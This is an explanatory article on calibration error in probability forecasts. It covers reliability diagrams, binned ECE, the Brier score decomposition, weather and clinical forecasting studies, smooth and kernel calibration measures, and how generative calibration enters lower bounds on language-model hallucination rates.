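# Calibration error: how miscalibration is defined and measured, and how it enters lower bounds on the errors of generative models

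## What it means for probabilities to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. Calibration error is the general name for measures of how far a forecaster falls short of this. The idea comes from meteorology, and statisticians and computer scientists now apply it to anything that outputs probabilities, including medical risk scores, image classifiers and large language models (the programs behind chatbots). Since 2024, some theorems that set a minimum on how often a language model states falsehoods have included a form of calibration error as a subtracted term. Their implications for a real model depend on what that term measures and how large it is.

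The standard illustration is a weather forecaster. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, takes a long run of daily rain forecasts, picks out the days on which the forecast was close to some value, and finds the share of those days on which it rained. If the share matches the forecast at every value, the forecaster is well calibrated. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given that":

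P(event | prediction = z) = z, for every z that the forecaster uses.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and an 80% chance on 50 other days. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30 of the 100 days and 40 of the 50. If it rains on only 20 of the 100, the forecaster is miscalibrated at 30%. Dawid mentions a common suggestion that in such cases the listener should treat a forecast of 30% as 20%.

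Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may give an 80% chance of rain before a dry day. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) quotes the Met Office, Britain's weather service, as saying that, over many days with an 80% forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them.

The definition also doesn't use a "true" probability of rain on a given day, a notion that Dawid found hard to pin down and was content to avoid. So two calibrated forecasters can disagree about tomorrow. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), one says 60% and the other 30%. Both can be calibrated because they group days differently, and it can rain on 60% of the days the first forecaster groups with tomorrow and on 30% of the days the second does.

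Users can take calibrated probabilities at face value. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with the decision to carry an umbrella. In their example, the loss is 0.1 for carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 for going without on a wet day. If the chance of rain is z, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − z) for carrying the umbrella and 0.9 × z for going without. These are equal at z = 0.1, so the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. This rule is best for someone with the best possible forecasts, and it is still best for someone who has only calibrated forecasts. It can fail badly with a miscalibrated forecaster, because it might usually rain on the days marked 5%.

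### Calibrated and still useless

Calibration is a minimal requirement. Dawid notes that a forecaster can meet it by giving the long-term frequency of rain every day. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, the only forecast value z is then 20%, and it rains on 20% of the days with that forecast. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to hold a party outdoors on Saturday.

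*Calibeating* (2022) considers weather that alternates, with rain on odd days and none on even days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and so is one who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day. A third, who says 70% before each wet day and 20% before each dry day, is miscalibrated, because it rains on all of the 70% days and none of the 20% days. Most people would still prefer the third forecaster to the first, because anyone who reads "above 50%" as "rain" will be right every day. The third also has a lower squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0), at 0.065 compared with 0.25 for the first.

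Calibration is separate from both accuracy, the share of right answers, and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. A common measure of the ability to tell them apart is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so raising every confidence by the same amount leaves it unchanged but can ruin calibration.

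Calibration is also measured on average over a whole population. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease-risk predictor that is calibrated over all patients but miscalibrated for the few with a particular medical history.

### Language models as probability distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it, then multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole text. We write q for the model's distribution over texts and p for the distribution its training texts come from.

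The same model q can be used, unchanged, to predict text or to generate it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) shows why this matters with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if we use the same probabilities to generate whole sentences like the example, each with a name, a dish, a place and a day, nearly all of them will be false.

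Training comes in two stages. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large collection of text by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over texts x drawn from p, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives them:

L(q) = E[−log q(x)], for x drawn from p.

A text with model probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the loss before averaging, and one with probability 1/1000 adds 6.9. A text with probability zero makes the loss infinite. The loss is lowest when q equals p, though reaching that point exactly would take an impossible amount of data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that two trivial models would never state a falsehood: one that answers "I don't know" to everything, and one that recites documents from an error-free training set. Both give zero probability to nearly everything that people will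 write, so cross-entropy training moves a model away from both.

Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developers reward some outputs over others. Because the target is no longer the cross-entropy loss, there is no general reason to expect post-training to preserve calibration acquired in pretraining.

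The theorems measure how far q is from p by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over single outcomes. If four outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under p, and 0.25 each under q, the distributions differ most on the set of the first two outcomes. That set has probability 0.7 under p and 0.5 under q, so the distance is 0.2. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when no outcome has positive probability under both.

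OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Real answers often contain several vague claims, and people disagree about which of them fit this definition. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) avoid this dispute by dividing the plausible texts into a valid set and an error set without specifying the exact boundary. Their results hold wherever the boundary is drawn. The generative error rate is the probability that a text drawn from q is in the error set. If the error set holds the plausible falsehoods, this is the hallucination rate. "I don't know" counts as valid. For birthdays, the error set is much larger than the valid set, with 364 wrong dates for every right one.

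### One birthday question, three probabilities

In May 2025 the same group asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. At least three probabilities in this example could be examined for calibration, and most confusion about the theorems comes from treating them as the same.

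Calibration can be defined for the probability that a model gives to an answer option. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for someone's birthday and offers four dates marked A to D. The model gives each letter a probability of coming next. It is calibrated if, over many such questions, the options to which it gives probability z are correct a fraction z of the time. A model with no information about birthdays can be calibrated by giving 25% to each letter. Showing the options matters because, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explain in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the probability of an answer is otherwise split among its many wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". For free-form answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many replies and group them by meaning.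 If 40 of 100 replies amount to "15 June", and no other date comes up more often, the model's confidence is 40%. Calibration again requires that answers with 40% confidence be correct 40% of the time.

Another is the confidence that the model states in words. In an example from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), GPT-3 answers 897 to the sum 952 − 55 and adds "Confidence: 61%". The model generates that 61% as text, so it need not match the probability that the model gave to "897". A model that answers a question about a birthday with "15 June, and I am 90% sure" is calibrated if nine in ten of its "90% sure" answers are right. A model with no information about birthdays could still be calibrated by naming a date and stating a confidence of 0.3%, or about 1 in 365. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while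 its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Researchers who compare the two disagree on which is usually better calibrated, according to the review of earlier work in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026).

The theorems about falsehoods concern the probability that the model, when writing freely, produces the statement that Kalai was born on 15 June. Calibration compares this probability with how often the statement occurs in the kind of text the model learned from, whether or not the statement is true. Kalai and Vempala group together all statements that the model generates with the same probability z, and call the model calibrated if, for every z, the average probability of those statements under p is also z. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (2019) had already given an equivalent definition for whole distributions, which requires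 each such group to have the same total probability under q as under p.

In a simplified case where this birthday is the only fact and the training text always gives the right date, p puts all its probability on one true statement. If the training sample happens to omit the date and the model gives each possible date probability 1/365, all 365 statements fall in one group, whose total probability is 1 under both q and p. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but what it writes is false 364 times in 365. A model that always writes the same wrong date, such as "15 June", is miscalibrated and always wrong. A model that always writes "I don't know" is never wrong, but it is also miscalibrated, because it gives probability 1 to a sentence that p never produces. So a model can be calibrated in this sense by spreading its guesses as it should, and it can avoid error by giving up calibration. The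 lower bounds on generative error quantify this tradeoff.

A generation probability also differs from a degree of belief. Statements of Einstein's birthday make up a minute share of all text, so a good model of text gives them a minute probability, however certain the date is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) likewise distinguishes how often an answer occurs from how likely it is to be true. Calibration on single tokens doesn't ensure coherent text either. Kalai and Vempala note that the old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were naturally calibrated token by token but wrote mostly gibberish.

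The different kinds of calibration are easy to confuse because the literature puts them side by side. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's calibration plot for GPT-4 in the paper that contains their theorem, and warn in the caption that the plot comes from a multiple-choice test and does not show generative calibration. We cannot infer that the subtracted term in the theorem is small from a good plot of that kind, or that it is large from a chatbot overstating its confidence in words.

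### Kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence about calibration comes from comparing past forecasts with outcomes. These records are finite and the true frequencies are unknown, so any error computed from them, such as the expected calibration error (the average gap between prediction and frequency), is an estimate that may be inaccurate. Mathematical proofs can establish, for all predictors, which departures from calibration a given measure detects and which ones no finite sample could reveal. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true probabilities and can therefore see how far an estimate is from the true error, but only in the chosen setting.

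Measurements on trained classifiers and language models describe only the systems and questions tested, and each measurement covers one kind of probability. Applying a result about answer options to generated statements requires further argument. Proofs about generation cover every model that meets their assumptions, which usually include error-free training data. They establish an inequality but not the size of its terms for any model in use. To learn whether changing a model's calibration changes how often it states falsehoods, researchers have to train models, deliberately alter their calibration and count the false statements.

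## Forecast records: the reliability diagram and the errors computed from it

A reliability diagram, also known as a calibration curve, shows whether past forecasts were calibrated. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) describe how to draw one from many forecasts with known outcomes. The first step is to sort the forecasts into groups with the same or nearly the same probability. Each group then becomes a point on the diagram, with its average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie on or near the diagonal, where the two are equal.

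Suppose a forecaster gave the chance of rain on 100 days and used only three values.

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Frequency minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The point for 0.2 lies a little above the diagonal because it rained more often than forecast, and the points for 0.5 and 0.8 lie below because it rained less often.

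Overconfidence looks different on the diagram depending on what the forecasts are about. If they express confidence in one's own answers, any point below the diagonal shows overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of someone who is right on only 70% of the statements they call 80% likely. Someone who is right on 95% of them is underconfident, and their point lies above the diagonal. (*Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey by Wang (2023), mistakenly swaps these two labels.) Rain forecasts are different because a low probability of rain is a confident forecast of a dry day. Overconfidence then puts points above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. Underconfidence makes it steeper. The curve for the 100-day record is flatter, with observed frequencies running only from 0.25 to 0.70 as the forecasts run from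 0.2 to 0.8. The forecaster also expected too much rain overall, since the average forecast was 0.47 and it rained on 43 of the 100 days.

The curve doesn't show how many forecasts lie behind each point, so analysts usually add a histogram of how often the forecaster used each value. In the US Weather Bureau's rain forecasts from 1967 and 1968, for example, the curve for forecasts made further ahead was much further from the diagonal, but mostly at high probabilities, which forecasters seldom used that far ahead. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts, grew only from 0.03 for the nearest period to 0.05 for the furthest.

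### One number for the whole curve

That weighted average is the binned ECE. Let N be the total number of forecasts. For each group, let n be the number of forecasts in it, z their average and f the observed frequency. Then

binned ECE = Σ (n/N) × |f − z|,

where Σ means adding up over the groups. For the 100 days this is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.08. Without the absolute values, the gaps would partly cancel and leave −0.04, which is just the difference between the 43% of days with rain and the average forecast of 47%.

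The psychologists Adams and Adams proposed this average in 1961 under the name "mean absolute discrepancy score", though Wang credits it to a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht.

Two other summaries use the same gaps:

maximum calibration error = the largest |f − z| in any group

root-mean-square calibration error = √( Σ (n/N) × (f − z)² )

In the example the maximum is 0.10. The root-mean-square error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.007, or about 0.084. The root-mean-square error is never below the binned ECE or above the maximum, and it gives large gaps more weight than the binned ECE does. Wang recommends the maximum for high-risk uses, where a large error in one range could do harm even if the average error is small. However, a group with only a handful of forecasts can determine the maximum. None of these numbers shows whether the forecasts are overconfident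 or underconfident, so the diagram is still needed.

### The Brier score and its three parts

Calibration errors are no good for ranking forecasters, since anyone who always gives the long-run frequency has a calibration error of zero. Meteorologists generally use the squared error instead, which they call the Brier score. It is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability of the event.

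In the example, each of the 10 wet days with a forecast of 0.2 adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and each of the 30 dry ones adds 0.04, which makes 7.6. The 30 days at 0.5 add 0.25 each, or 7.5. The 21 wet and 9 dry days at 0.8 add 21 × 0.04 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.6. Dividing the total, 21.7, by the 100 days gives a Brier score of 0.217.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts. With r for the overall frequency of rain, here 0.43,

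Brier score = Σ (n/N) × (f − z)² − Σ (n/N) × (f − r)² + r × (1 − r)

0.217 = 0.007 − 0.0351 + 0.2451

The first part, 0.007, is called reliability, though lower values are better. It is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. Resolution, 0.0351, measures how well the forecaster sorted the days into wetter and drier groups. The formula subtracts it because higher resolution is better. Uncertainty, 0.2451, depends only on how often it rained and is largest when rain and no rain are equally common.

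Someone who said 0.43 every day would have a reliability term of zero, no resolution and a Brier score of 0.2451. The forecaster in the example beats that score by 0.0281 despite being off the diagonal at every point. Replacing the forecasts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with the observed frequencies 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70 would remove the miscalibration but lower the score only from 0.217 to 0.210. Nearly all the remaining error comes from wet and dry days that got the same forecast, and removing it would require groups that were all wet or all dry.

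### Rain forecasters and clinicians

Lichtenstein and colleagues begin their review with W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, who in 1906 reported on 1,951 weather predictions that he had graded by how sure he was. The predictions he thought almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, the normal ones 93.8% and the doubtful ones 78.7%. Cooke's grades sorted his predictions well, but they weren't probabilities, so they can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

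When forecasters began to give probabilities, they often overestimated the chance of rain. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City did so in 1,095 forecasts published in 1951, and Murphy and Robert Winkler found the same in 7,188 forecasts from Seattle and Great Falls, Montana, published in 1974. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the Salt Lake City overestimates might be a natural kind of hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

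The Weather Bureau's record is larger and shows better calibration. Each of its curves is based on more than 16,800 forecasts, and the average gap for the nearest period was 0.03. Murphy attributed the better calibration to the forecasters' years of practice with probabilities and to their making these forecasts on the job, whereas some of the earlier ones came from experiments.

In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) tested 14 forecasters at the National Weather Service office in St. Louis between November 1972 and March 1973. The forecasters estimated the average chance of measurable rain or snow at a point in the metropolitan area, and rain gauges at 20 places recorded the outcomes. Over 771 sets of forecasts, the average forecast was within 0.002 of the observed frequency of 0.227. Errors can cancel in an average, but the reliability diagram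 also showed good calibration. The forecasters were mildly underconfident, with low forecasts slightly too high and high forecasts slightly too low.

The same forecasters did much worse on a closely related question, the probability that it would rain somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of the 20 gauges. These forecasts averaged 24.0%, but it rained somewhere in 33.2% of the periods. In 59 of the 771 sets, the forecaster gave a lower probability of rain somewhere in the area than at one particular point in it, although rain at that point would count as rain in the area. The forecasters may have been mixing up the two questions. In a survey of almost 700 of the service's forecasters, only 40.1% preferred the official meaning of a rain probability, and 35.6% preferred "rain somewhere in the area". So good calibration on one question is weak evidence of good calibration on another,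 even for the same forecaster on the same day.

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes of this kind that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

Clinicians have generally done worse. In a 1962 study by Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 28 psychology undergraduates, 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists used 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients to judge whether each patient had come in for psychiatric or purely medical reasons, and said how sure they were. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates did worst, with an average confidence of 78% when 70% of their answers were right. On the easy profiles, people were underconfident, with an average confidence of 83% when 87%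 of their answers were right. Oskamp then gave some of the undergraduates feedback on their calibration. Their average confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%, so their calibration improved.

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, found that physicians at an outpatient clinic also erred in this direction, overestimating the probability of pneumonia. But the physicians responded sensibly to differences in how informative each symptom was, so their estimates probably had some resolution. According to a book quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, when doctors gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, about 15% of the patients had it.

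Weather forecasters see within a day whether they were right. Lichtenstein and colleagues think this daily practice probably explains the forecasters' better results, but they say nobody had yet worked out how much training and what feedback it takes to improve calibration.

### How much scatter to expect

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster usually won't get exactly 24 wet days out of 30 forecasts of 0.8. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) therefore adds "consistency bars" to the diagram, which show how far the observed frequencies would normally vary by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. In outline, a computer simulates an outcome for every forecast, using the stated probability of rain, and recalculates the frequency in each group. After many repetitions, each group's bar spans, say, the middle 90% of its simulated frequencies.

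If the days are treated as independent, the 90% bars for the 100-day record run from 0.10 to 0.30 for the forecast of 0.2, from 0.37 to 0.63 for 0.5, and from 0.67 to 0.90 for 0.8. The observed frequencies of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70 all fall inside their bars, so the record is not good evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated, even though its binned ECE is 0.08. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same forecasts would have an average binned ECE of about 0.06 over 100 days, because random scatter above or below the forecast counts as error. With the same frequencies over 1,000 days, all three points would fall well outside their bars, and the miscalibration would be clear.

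*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes such bars as pointwise, meaning that each applies to one forecast value at a time. On a diagram with many points, a few will fall outside their bars by chance. The usual calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but wet days tend to come in runs. If the forecasts don't fully account for those runs, the bars will be too narrow.

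### Bins chosen by hand and bins chosen by the data

The forecaster in the example used three values, so the groups were obvious. Statistical models and neural networks give probabilities such as 0.3172 that may never come up again, and someone has to decide how to group them. That decision can change the result. Suppose an analyst sorts the 100 days into two bins that meet at 0.5. If the forecasts of exactly 0.5 go into the lower bin, the excess of rain at 0.2 cancels most of the shortfall at 0.5, and the binned ECE is 0.04. If they go into the upper bin, it is 0.08. (Bins aren't the only source of such jumps, because the exact ECE can also change abruptly when forecasts change very slightly.)

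In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) found the same problem in real data, using 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016. For one forecasting method, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins looked drastically different. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts doesn't remove the instability, often because many forecasts share the same value at a bin boundary.

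The pool-adjacent-violators method sets the bins from the data, on the assumption that a higher forecast should never mean a lower chance of rain. It starts with each distinct forecast in its own group, ordered from lowest to highest. Wherever a group has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, the method merges the two and computes their combined frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next. In the 100-day record they already rise, from 0.25 to 0.40 to 0.70, so the method merges nothing. If it had rained on only 6 of the 30 days with a forecast of 0.5, that group's frequency would be 0.20, below the 0.25 before it. The method would then merge the two groups into one of 70 days, 16 of them wet, with a frequency of 0.23.

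Merged groups appear as flat stretches on the diagram. The rain forecasts for Niamey included an ensemble of 52 runs from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The fitted curve for this ensemble is flat at 0.125 for forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 (0.17 to 0.38) and at 0.481 for forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52 (0.40 to 0.81). Within each stretch, higher forecasts did not indicate a higher chance of rain.

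Engineers had long used the same algorithm to correct miscalibrated outputs, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes its use for drawing diagrams as recent. The algorithm assumes that the curve never falls, and *Classifier Calibration* warns that the correction is suboptimal when the true curve does fall somewhere. Dimitriadis and colleagues reply that practitioners already dismiss such dips as artefacts, and that the constraint prevents the large spikes that come from bins with few forecasts. A real dip would still appear as a flat stretch away from the diagonal, but the diagram would not show how deep it was.

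The fitted curve also gives a more stable split of the Brier score. Murphy's formula is exact when all the forecasts in a group are identical, but not when a bin mixes different ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead replace each forecast with its fitted value and call the resulting improvement in the score miscalibration. Discrimination, which replaces resolution, is how much better the fitted values score than a constant forecast of the overall frequency. For the 100-day record, miscalibration is 0.007 and discrimination is 0.0351, the same as before, because there was nothing to merge. The results for Niamey were as follows.

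| Forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Reference forecast based on past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

Uncertainty was 0.244 for every forecast, which is also the score for forecasting the season's overall frequency of rain every day. The raw ensemble scored worse than that. It separated wet days from dry ones better than the climate-based forecast did, but its miscalibration added more to its score than its discrimination subtracted. The statistical model and the corrected ensemble, in the last two rows, were almost equally miscalibrated, but the statistical model discriminated nearly twice as well.

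### More than two outcomes

An image classifier or a model answering a multiple-choice question gives a list of probabilities, one for each option, and there is more than one way to ask whether the list is calibrated. Top-label calibration considers only the option with the highest probability. Among the cases in which that probability is z, the chosen option should be right a fraction z of the time. Class-by-class calibration applies the ordinary definition to each option in turn, so that when "snow" gets probability z, it snows a fraction z of the time. Full-vector calibration is the strictest and implies the other two. Among all the cases with the same complete list, every option must occur as often as its entry in the list:

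P(outcome is i | list = v) = vᵢ, for every option i and every list v that the predictor uses.

Top-label ECE can miss large errors in the probabilities of the other classes. Suppose a forecaster says 60% dry, 30% rain and 10% snow on each of 100 winter days, and 60 days are dry, 10 have rain and 30 have snow. The top label is always "dry" at 60%, and it is right 60% of the time, so the top-label ECE is zero. But it snowed three times as often as forecast and rained a third as often. The gaps are 0 for dry and 0.20 each for rain and snow, so class-wise ECE, which averages the binned ECEs of the classes, is about 0.13.

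Averaging over classes can also hide errors. If the same two gaps of 0.20 were the only ones among 1,000 classes, the class-wise ECE would be 0.0004.

Full-vector calibration avoids both problems but needs far more data. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible lists for three options and 92,378 for ten. Most of the lists for ten options would occur too rarely in a record to give a usable frequency. This is a practical reason to report top-label error, which needs only one diagram for any number of options.

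### What past forecasts cannot settle

Measured calibration depends on how the forecast event is defined. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, made 3,174 rain forecasts for six-hour periods and 2,936 for twelve-hour periods, but it was unclear whether they had meant to include traces of rain too small to measure. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces counted as rain but too high if they didn't. The twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces didn't count but too low if they did.

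A good overall curve can also hide large errors that cancel. In a 1960 experiment by Clarke, five listeners tried to identify spoken words through noise and rated their confidence. Each listener seemed well calibrated on average across all the words, but they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to hear and underconfident about easy ones. Splitting the record by difficulty revealed these errors, but an analyst can only split a record by features that someone wrote down.

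A bad curve is also ambiguous. If an experimenter asks many people a few misleading questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, most will make the same mistakes and the group will look overconfident. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue more generally that people whose probabilities are consistent with one another should always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Rain forecasters get this feedback, but people answering a quiz usually don't. A poor quiz result may therefore reflect one mistaken assumption that affected many answers, and does not by itself prove that the person's probabilities were inconsistent.

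Observed frequencies are hardest to estimate when no forecast repeats, because each probability then has a single outcome and its observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. To draw a curve, an analyst has to assume something about nearby forecasts. Binning treats them as alike, while the monotone method assumes only that the event is no less likely when the forecast is higher.

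## Mathematical results on what a calibration measure can capture

The calibration errors computed so far came from finite records. Mathematicians also define the expected calibration error for a whole population:

ECE(f) = E | E[y | f(x)] − f(x) |.

Here x is a case, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and f(x) is the predictor's probability that y = 1. The inner average, E[y | f(x)], is the frequency of the event among all cases with the same prediction, and the outer average runs over all cases. ECE is zero exactly when the predictor is calibrated. Its main defect is that it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the predictions can make it jump.

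Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use an example with two equally common cases to show that a small change in forecasts can cause a large change in ECE. In weather terms, half the days are dry and half are wet. A forecaster who says 0.50 every day is calibrated, so ECE is 0. If the forecaster instead says 0.49 before each dry day and 0.51 before each wet day, it rains on none of the 0.49 days and all of the 0.51 days. The gap is 0.49 in both groups, so ECE is 0.49. If the forecasts differ from 0.50 by a smaller amount ε, ECE is 1/2 − ε, which is even larger.

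Binning the forecasts doesn't fix this. Ten bins of equal width have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two forecasts and gives a binned ECE of 0.49. With eleven bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin, where the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 0.5, so the binned ECE is 0 even though the forecaster is miscalibrated.

### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues argue that any measure needs a ground truth to be judged against, and they propose the distance from calibration:

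distance(f) = the smallest value of E | f(x) − g(x) | over all perfectly calibrated predictors g.

The example has only two calibrated predictors. One gives 0.50 every day, and the other gives 0 before dry days and 1 before wet days. The forecaster who gives 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.01 away from the first and 0.49 from the second, so the distance from calibration is 0.01.

ECE is also a distance to a calibrated predictor, but that predictor is always the one that replaces each forecast with the frequency observed at that forecast. In the example, it outputs 0 and 1. ECE is therefore never smaller than the distance from calibration. A small ECE guarantees that a predictor is close to calibrated, but a predictor with a large ECE may also be close.

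The distance also has the drawback of depending on the cases themselves, not only on their forecasts and outcomes. The two towns below, adapted from a proof by Błasiok and colleagues, have the same four kinds of day and the same forecasts but different weather.

| Kind of day | Share of days | Forecast | Chance of rain, town 1 | Chance of rain, town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
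| B | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

In both towns it rains on 40% of the days with a forecast of 0.6 and on 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.4. A list of forecasts and outcomes doesn't show which town it came from. But in town 1, changing A to 0.4 and D to 0.6 would make the forecaster calibrated. This moves a fifth of the forecasts by 0.2, so the distance is 0.04. In town 2, the nearest calibrated predictor predicts 0.5 every day, and the distance is 0.1.

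### Measures that track the distance

Most calibration measures use only forecasts and outcomes, so the best they can do is approximate the distance. Smooth calibration error is one that does:

smCE(f) = the largest value of E[ w(f(x)) × (y − f(x)) ] over all allowed weight functions w.

A weight function gives each forecast value a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do. Without this limit on the difference, the weight could be 1 wherever it rains more often than forecast and −1 wherever it rains less often, and the result would be ECE.

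For the forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, outcome minus forecast is −0.49 on dry days and +0.49 on wet days. The weighted average is therefore 1/2 × 0.49 × (w(0.51) − w(0.49)). The two weights can differ by at most 0.02, so the smooth calibration error is 0.0049. For a general shift ε, the error is ε × (1/2 − ε), which shrinks to zero with the shift instead of jumping.

To relate this to the distance, Błasiok and colleagues define the lower distance, the smallest distance from calibration that any population with the same forecasts and outcomes could have. They prove that

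1/2 × lower distance ≤ smCE ≤ 2 × lower distance,

lower distance ≤ distance ≤ 4 × √(lower distance).

Together these give smCE/2 ≤ distance ≤ 4 × √(2 × smCE).

The two towns show that the square root is unavoidable. Suppose the forecasts are 0.5 + α and 0.5 − α instead of 0.6 and 0.4, A and D each make up a share α of the days, and the chances of rain in town 2 are 0.5 − α and 0.5 + α. The smooth calibration error is then 2α² in both towns, which is half the product of a gap of 2α and a difference in weights of 2α. The distance is 4α² in town 1 and α in town 2. (Błasiok and colleagues write 2α² for the smaller distance, but their construction gives 4α², which doesn't affect the conclusion.) When α shrinks tenfold, the distance shrinks a hundredfold in town 1 and tenfold in town 2. The two towns' records remain identical, so no measure based on forecasts and outcomes alone can track both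 distances.

The upper bound is also loose in absolute terms. With α = 0.1, the smooth calibration error is 0.02, and the formula allows a distance of up to 0.8. The bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only if the smooth calibration error is about 0.0003 or less.

Interval calibration error adds the average bin width to the binned ECE, as a penalty for letting errors at different forecasts cancel, and takes the smallest total over all ways of dividing the forecasts into bins. The total for any single choice of bins is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, so a model whose true binned ECE is 0.03 with ten bins of width 0.1 is within 0.13 of calibration. Błasiok and colleagues recommend that anyone who must use binned ECE add the average bin width, because binned ECE alone does not give such a bound.

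Kernel calibration error compares the errors of all pairs of cases and gives less weight to pairs whose forecasts z are far apart:

kCE = √( (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − zᵢ)(yⱼ − zⱼ) × exp(−|zᵢ − zⱼ|) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j among N cases. This exponential weight, called the Laplace kernel, keeps the measure tied to the distance. The bell-shaped Gaussian kernel, another common choice, doesn't.

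| Measure | 0.50 every day | 0.49 if dry, 0.51 if wet |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, 10 bins | 0 | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, 11 bins | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | 0 | 0.01 |
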